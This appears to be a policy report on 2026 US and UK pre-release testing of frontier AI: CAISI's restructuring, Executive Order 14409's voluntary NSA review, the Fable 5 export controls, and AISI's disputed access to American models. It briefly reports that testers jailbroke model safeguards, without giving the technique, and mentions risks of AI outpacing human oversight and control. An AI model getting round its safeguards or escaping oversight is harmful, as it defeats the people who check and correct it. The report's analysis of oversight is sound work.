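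OpenAI sided with CAISI and publicly called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the unit as capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, because it has worked with CAISI since 2024 and a review by security agencies might delay its releases. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to defend CAISI if it wanted as little outside testing as possible.

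CAISI has not been completely silent. On 23 July it and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, and in October NIST helped to write the voluntary practices for testing AI agents. Neither document gave the public any new information about American models, because the first was about a Chinese model and the second contains advice rather than test results.

On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask about CAISI's lack of a permanent director and its evaluations of Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). He objected that the latest evaluations no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He reminded Lutnick that the AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of them "as appropriate".

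Ten days earlier, five Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain publicly how it decides to restrict access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Their concern was broader than CAISI's reports.

Members of the minority party have few ways to force an answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She set a deadline of 6 November. Her complaint covers the whole department, so it doesn't show that officials are hiding anything about CAISI in particular.

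### A new name and a shorter line to the White House

The centre's next change of name was unrelated to testing. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications. CAISI became CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for the new term. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms have the same meaning for now, and that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on companies. The new name doesn't mean that the centre now tests only systems more intelligent than people.

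On 12 October the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The three would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

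The Associated Press published a similar account on 8 November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the news agency that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

All the sources for the move are unnamed. The Information's include current officials and the Associated Press's include former ones, so the claim that the White House is taking more direct control doesn't depend on one group with one motive. Details such as how many staff are involved and whether the arrangement is permanent are less certain.

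Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence. They told the Associated Press that political officials could change or suppress findings on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, sees a broader shift by the administration towards treating model safety as a national security matter, and therefore keeping it secret. He thinks such important decisions need a public explanation. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn questions the purpose of government testing if companies also hire their own outside evaluators, as six of them promised to do in a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September.

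Others think the centre will gain influence. They told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money than its current $10 million a year. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The argument is reasonable, given that security officials had reportedly pushed the centre aside in June. It also has some support on the record. At a House hearing in July, Kratsios said that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.

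Both readings could be right. A result that reaches the White House quickly may affect a decision that a public report would come too late to change. But the centre was never independent in the way a court is, since the Commerce Department could replace its director within days. Publication offered some protection, because a minister can ignore a published finding but can't easily rewrite it. Cairncross, one of the two men who would now oversee the centre's officials, reportedly told it to stop publishing. Until the reports resume, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the centre has gained influence or has only stopped publishing.

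Congress could write the centre into law. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to do so, H.R. 9363, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre a permanent unit within NIST.

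## The US review before release: Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs security agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable AI models before release. Trump had planned to sign in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). It is unclear how much he changed the order after that. SiliconANGLE describes the signed order as narrower than the May version, while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May.

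### How the review works

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework around it. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a review has these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures the model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether it crosses the threshold.
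2. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

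The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public may wait considerably longer. The government may also get less than 30 days, and it is unclear from the order whether the test used to decide if a model is covered counts toward the 30 days. On the UK institute's schedule, even the full 30 days would leave little time for red teaming.

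The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI's agreements with the companies allow the government to test for that danger too.

The review's narrow focus fits the rest of the order, which is mostly about defending computer systems. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first, and the review is partly a way to give defenders a head start. For the same reason, the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

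The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the new category to dual-use goods such as lasers and sensors, which have both civilian and military uses. It describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety (making systems behave as people want) to security against attacks. It also lists ways a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

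### What is left to NIST

Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order doesn't name CAISI, although CAISI was already testing models before their release.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice. There is a good argument for it, since the NSA knows how serious attackers work and can build tests on knowledge that it could never publish. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and therefore a reason to keep what it learns secret.

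Funding is also uncertain because the order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse. It is unclear what resources the agencies have for building a benchmark. The Service adds that a government store of model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took a much less voluntary step. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. When someone asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, another model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

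On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter under its export-control powers. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The requirement covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). The letter didn't order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying.

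The government was worried about a jailbreak. It said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

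Outsiders can't judge who was right, but a jailbreak alone can't have been reason enough to stop a model. By the end of 2025 the UK institute had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so a rule against any model that can be jailbroken would have stopped them all. The risk depends on how much effort the jailbreak takes and what an attacker gains from it, and the government published no standard for either.

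On 26 June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Neither side explained what had changed technically. Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

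OpenAI held back a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, during the same weeks. On 26 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that at the government's request the company would first release it only to partners the administration had approved. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restriction lasted two weeks, that roughly 100 organisations had access, and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default".

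The benchmark wasn't due until August, so neither case tested the order's own procedure. But both showed how little the order's disclaimer protects a developer. The disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, and a later section preserves all the departments' existing powers, including export control. Ghaffary and Eastland note that lawyers question whether export control covers access to an AI model, but Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

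### A framework that few people have read

The White House finished the framework on time and briefed companies in early August. Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. On 4 August Axios reported that the public would not see the framework.

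CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that, as of September, the administration had given no sign of when it might publish the document. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public learns about individual reviews mostly from the companies. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but that doesn't reveal what the reviewers tested or found.

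Anonymous sources told Politico that the reviews would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. If so, the framework would not cover the strongest Chinese open-weight models, even though the UK institute found them only months behind on cyber tasks. This gap may be unavoidable, since the administration could hardly expect a Chinese company to give the NSA an unreleased model.

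Open-source developers in general have less information than the large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left them out of the preview. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't easily decide whether to opt in. The order's stages are also a poor fit for open-weight models, because nobody can recall such a model if a problem appears after the partner stage.

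A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

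### Is it a licence in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain because the administration has asked companies to keep some new models from British testers.

The critics of that label have a strong legal case. De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, points out that an executive order can't create mandatory rules, penalties or licences unless it uses powers that Congress has already granted. She argues that the administration can't force a company to hand over a model unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the order as broadly continuing a mostly voluntary approach.

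But a company also has to consider what might happen if it refuses. De Mooy herself thinks the developers probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, a government order was keeping its main rival's newest models offline, so the government hardly needed to threaten OpenAI. Ropes & Gray expected milder pressure when the executive order came out, warning that the review windows and the partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

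In June 2026, release did depend on permission for two companies. Fable 5 needed a licence for foreign users, although the demand came after its release, and the administration approved the first users of GPT-5.6. It is less clear whether this has continued under the August framework. The best evidence against Conner's label would be a developer that declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. But companies don't have to say whether they took part, so outsiders might never learn of such a case.

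An informal licence can be worse for a developer than a formal one, because it has no deadline or right of appeal. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons for each decision and an appeal to another authority. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". The company had an obvious grievance at the time, but the law it was asking for could also be used against its own models.

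### What needs to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer who knew them could train a model on them, and might prefer a low score, because a model below the threshold avoids the review. Publishing detailed tasks and results could also show attackers which models are best at which kinds of attack.

Reed, a columnist at Semafor, partly defends the secrecy on other grounds. He argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the private sector knows more about the subject than the government does. He thinks the review's real use is to show the government what is coming, which may help it with both attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this information private anyway. If he is right, the public shouldn't treat a completed review as a safety check. But a company can still advertise that its model went through one,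 and customers can't find out how little that may mean.

These arguments don't justify hiding the whole framework. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that details useful to attackers should remain classified, but says the government has no reason to conceal the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. Unless these are public, it argues, people can suspect that any result, pass or fail, reflects favouritism or politics.

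Export controls offer a precedent. De Mooy writes that the US has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could use the thresholds to work out whether the rules applied to them. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act similarly has public criteria for classifying models.

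It is hard to find a number for AI that works as well as key length does for encryption. The obvious candidate is the computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. President Biden's 2023 order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. But De Mooy concedes that a developer can structure training to stay under the threshold, and that further training that uses little computing power can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. Testing a single model also doesn't measure what several agents can do when they share tools and memory.

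It might work better to describe the required level of skill in words. The administration could say, for instance, that it will review any model able to take over a simulated company network without help. The UK institute already publishes the number of steps in its cyber ranges, the defences they lack and how often each model succeeds, without giving away the solutions. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can't escape a review by scoring badly on a UK range. But a developer can only train against tasks it can reconstruct, and it couldn't reconstruct them from a description of the required skill.

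The number of reviews, their length and their outcomes need even less protection. De Mooy proposes publishing them every year, with prompt public notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. I can't see how an attacker would use these figures, and they would resolve much of the question about licensing.

### Proposals for the order, and bills in Congress

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) proposes keeping the order but changing two parts of it. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Department of War bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish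 criteria for trusted partners.

The research centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the government funds them, and several already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they are better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the review lasts only 30 days. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners looks easier and would directly address the unexplained list of about 100 organisations. The administration could adopt both proposals without Congress, so the elections of November 2026 did not decide whether they would be adopted.

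The elections matter more for the federal bills. Two days after Trump signed the order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, which is ten times its current budget.

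The draft relies on private auditors for its compulsory checks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with powerful models and more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Before each release, they would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they found. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, the provision that drew the most opposition.

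A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House science committee approved its share of the package over the summer, but that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

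On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Any bill the outgoing Congress doesn't pass lapses in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

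A different bill would make the government's own review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access before they release a covered model or deploy one they have substantially modified. The NSA would examine chemical, biological and radiological dangers as well as cyber threats. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a company could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

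This would in effect be a licence with a deadline. If the government didn't finish in time, the company could release the model anyway, much as De Mooy recommends. The bill covers more dangers than the order and would give the review the legal basis it lacks. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the government review because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

Trump has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 3 December his officials met the six companies that had signed his accord in September, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Democrats' new majorities fall short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so a compulsory review would need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

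## Britain loses access to new American models, and Parliament asks for legal powers

Britain has no leading AI developer of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. AISI therefore sees most frontier models before release only if an American company agrees. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it first. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to temporarily withhold their next models from British testers. AISI was testing new American models again by mid-October, but in November a Commons committee said that Britain could no longer rely on goodwill and needed a law.

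### A tester without legal powers

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and that it would take legislation to change this. Its voluntary arrangements had failed before. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) says the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, because refusing went against what they had agreed at Bletchley.

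The next government didn't give the institute powers either. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it planned to, the minister, Clark (2025), answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Under that approach, health regulators oversee a hospital's AI tool. In April 2026 another minister, Narayan (2026), gave a similar answer in *Artificial Intelligence* to a question about compulsory safety assessments, and said AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. But this approach regulates a model only once someone uses it, and AISI does much of its work before then.

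The institute was renamed in February 2025, but its legal status did not change. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* and said it matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He described its staff as scientists who study how AI could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control.

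In a statement on 24 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government told MPs that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The word "Security" might otherwise suggest that the institute would now deal only with hostile people and not with models that act on their own, and Kyle's speech, which rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", could have strengthened that impression. The government also promised that AISI would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release.

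In the first half of 2026 developers mostly gave that consent. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, a restriction that lasted until the end of the month.

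### September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and offered it only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let American testers examine the model but not AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

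The best evidence about Mythos 5.1 is a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes from it. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the model's release that no organisation outside the US had access. He also confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. So Anthropic had not singled AISI out, and AISI had still been able to test at least one new American model.

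The quoted passages don't include Anthropic's reason for keeping the model in the US. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that some British officials suspected the Trump administration had asked it to, according to a Russian summary of the report, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said publicly that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The government therefore had some say in who got the model, but that doesn't prove it asked Anthropic to exclude AISI. After the export controls in June, Anthropic also had reason to be careful with foreign access even if nobody asked it to be.

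On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. A senior US official, also unnamed, defended the request, saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had answered ITPro's questions by 25 September, when ITPro published its article.

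The official's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI having tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. The US may have already finished its own review of Astra, which OpenAI had submitted to it, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, by then a Cabinet-level minister for AI, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, of which he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that "as a consequence of the conversations we've had" AISI would be able to test the newest models. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

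LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* was less cautious, describing the outcome as the reversal of a White House "ban" after Narayan's lobbying. Politico's sources had spoken of a request, and of a wait until the American tests were over. The British government's announcement is consistent with some American involvement. As relayed in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it said that the new evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. Britain would have had little need to consult the US government if access had depended on the companies alone.

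How long AISI went without access is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, which is also the time between Politico's report and a Telegraph article on 11 October, so they may have counted the days between the two reports. AISI's wait for Mythos 5.1 began on 1 September, and no minister has said whether it ever received that model. Even with access, AISI would not have run its riskiest cyber tests on the new models for part of the dispute, because of its own pause after the July incident.

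### What voluntary access depends on

AISI makes its agreements with companies, but a company also has to stay on good terms with its own government, as Anthropic had learned from the export controls in June. A developer's promise to AISI can't bind the White House. If AISI and the White House disagree, the developer will probably give in to the government that can shut down its product.

The arrangement does not require a company to warn AISI before it withholds a model, or to give a reason. AISI's access improved between 2024 and the spring of 2026 and then worsened, all without any change in British law. Ministers restored it by talking to the US government, so they may have to do the same for a later model.

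Even a temporary refusal matters, because a 17-day wait is longer than the one to two weeks AISI allows for its automated tests. Once a company sells a model in Britain, AISI can test the public version, but only with the safeguards in place and too late for the developer to fix a problem before release. AISI didn't have this option with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic didn't sell the model to the public.

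Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access. It could help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, for example by maintaining Inspect, its free evaluation software, which several other national institutes already use. It could also do more research in neglected areas, such as how to verify what an AI developer is doing. They argue that AISI is well placed to be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This would give AISI useful work that the US government couldn't interrupt, and perhaps something to bargain with, but the British government still wouldn't know what the next American model can do.

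### A clause in the cyber bill

In the 12 October speech, Narayan also promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the amendments would cover AI risks to essential services, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and how to review such incidents.

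Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and it might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, not to the AI companies.

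The clause the government tabled that month appears to go much further. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could penalise companies that refused. The powers would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier under the Bill.

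Smith opposes the clause, so her description may exaggerate its scope. But her objection to the procedure is strong, because powers over foreign companies that supply much of the economy deserve more scrutiny than this clause was likely to get. The government introduced it at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes, and Smith expected only one real opportunity to debate it, on 26 October.

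She also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models, which companies need for cyber defence and business. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The figures are weaker evidence against the clause than they look, because Britain had no law on frontier AI, so the 7% must have other causes. The EU does have such a law, and its figure is only four percentage points higher, though regulation could account for some of that difference.

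The Bill had not passed by the end of November, when 10 Downing Street's release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* restated the government's intention to pass it. The release describes tougher rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but doesn't mention powers over AI developers.

### Ten gaps and a new regulator

Byrne's committee had been trying to question AISI since July. On 7 September Byrne complained to de Zoete, in a letter published as *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that AISI had not confirmed a meeting for almost two months and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, heard AISI on 13 October. It also questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta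 and Google DeepMind. Afterwards, Byrne said in UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act.

Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (2026). Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an attack by the opposition. The committee praises AISI's work but concludes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

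The committee names ten gaps in British safeguards. The table matches each gap with the most relevant of the committee's proposals, as summarised by SCL, a British society for technology law.

| Gap | Related proposal |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers set the limits, using AISI's technical evidence |
| No statutory power of access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
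| No independent check of safety claims | A new regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No proof of safety before release | Developers have to substantiate their safety claims |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |
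| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Britain seeks international cooperation on high-risk releases |
| Unclear liability and redress | The law clarifies who is responsible along the supply chain |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff get protected channels for raising concerns |

The committee wants these changes in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Developers had told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models, but it found that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It wants elected ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because it considers that a political choice rather than a technical one.

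Under the proposals, a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would also trigger a new assessment. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview support this, since a later version solved a cyber range that the first version had failed. But developers update their products constantly, and it is hard to decide which changes are material before anyone has tested them.

### The prime minister's announcements

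On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, that AI was close to a tipping point. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. At his request, AISI published the letter it had sent him about the risks.

AISI was more cautious than some of the headlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, it called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that on the current course, AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham told MPs that AISI believed this could happen but was not certain, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV says.

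Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, at the end of Britain's year in the chair. Before the G20 meets in Miami, AISI is to publish the proposed voluntary international standards that it mentioned in its letter. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

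The third guardrail matters most for AISI's access to models. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but Downing Street's announcement did not require them to accept that help. An international duty would be hard to establish without the US, where most of the companies are based, and President Trump has dismissed the idea of such guardrails.

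These announcements came twelve days after the committee's report but weren't the formal reply, which by convention is due within two months. They partly meet the committee's request for clear G20 objectives, but include neither the AI Safety and Security Bill nor the new regulator. The committee had warned against letting the search for an international agreement delay protections at home.

### Keeping the tester and the regulator apart

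In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had proposed a single statutory AI body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. Byrne's committee would instead leave the testing with AISI and give the power to punish to another body.

Such powers could make developers less candid with AISI, which is a good reason not to grant them. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer the model's weaknesses. Developers already have reason to fear lawsuits when they disclose a risk, and they would have more to lose if AISI could suspend their product.

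On the other hand, a body without powers can be refused access, as AISI was with Mythos 5.1. Whether AISI would lose more information than it gained by having powers depends partly on how often companies refuse. AISI has publicly confirmed no other refusal in 2026, which suggests that it still gets a lot through goodwill. But it also matters which models companies hold back. Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects in which AISI looks for the most serious dangers. Even rare refusals could keep AISI from testing the models it most needs to if companies hold back the most dangerous ones.

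Dividing the work between two bodies may not keep companies candid. If AISI's evidence informs the rules and the regulator enforces them, a company will assume that whatever it tells AISI can reach the regulator. Parliament could limit what AISI passes on, for example to test results and signs of serious danger, and keep conversations with engineers confidential. British aviation works in a similar way, with air accident investigators who don't assign blame and a separate authority that regulates the airlines. But the less AISI shares, the more the regulator would have to find out for itself, and both bodies would compete for the same few specialists.

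AISI's accident in July is another reason to have a separate regulator. AISI chose to pause its riskiest tests afterwards and chose when to resume them. If it were also the regulator, it would have to investigate itself. A separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk testing could oversee AISI too, provided the law covered public bodies as well as companies.

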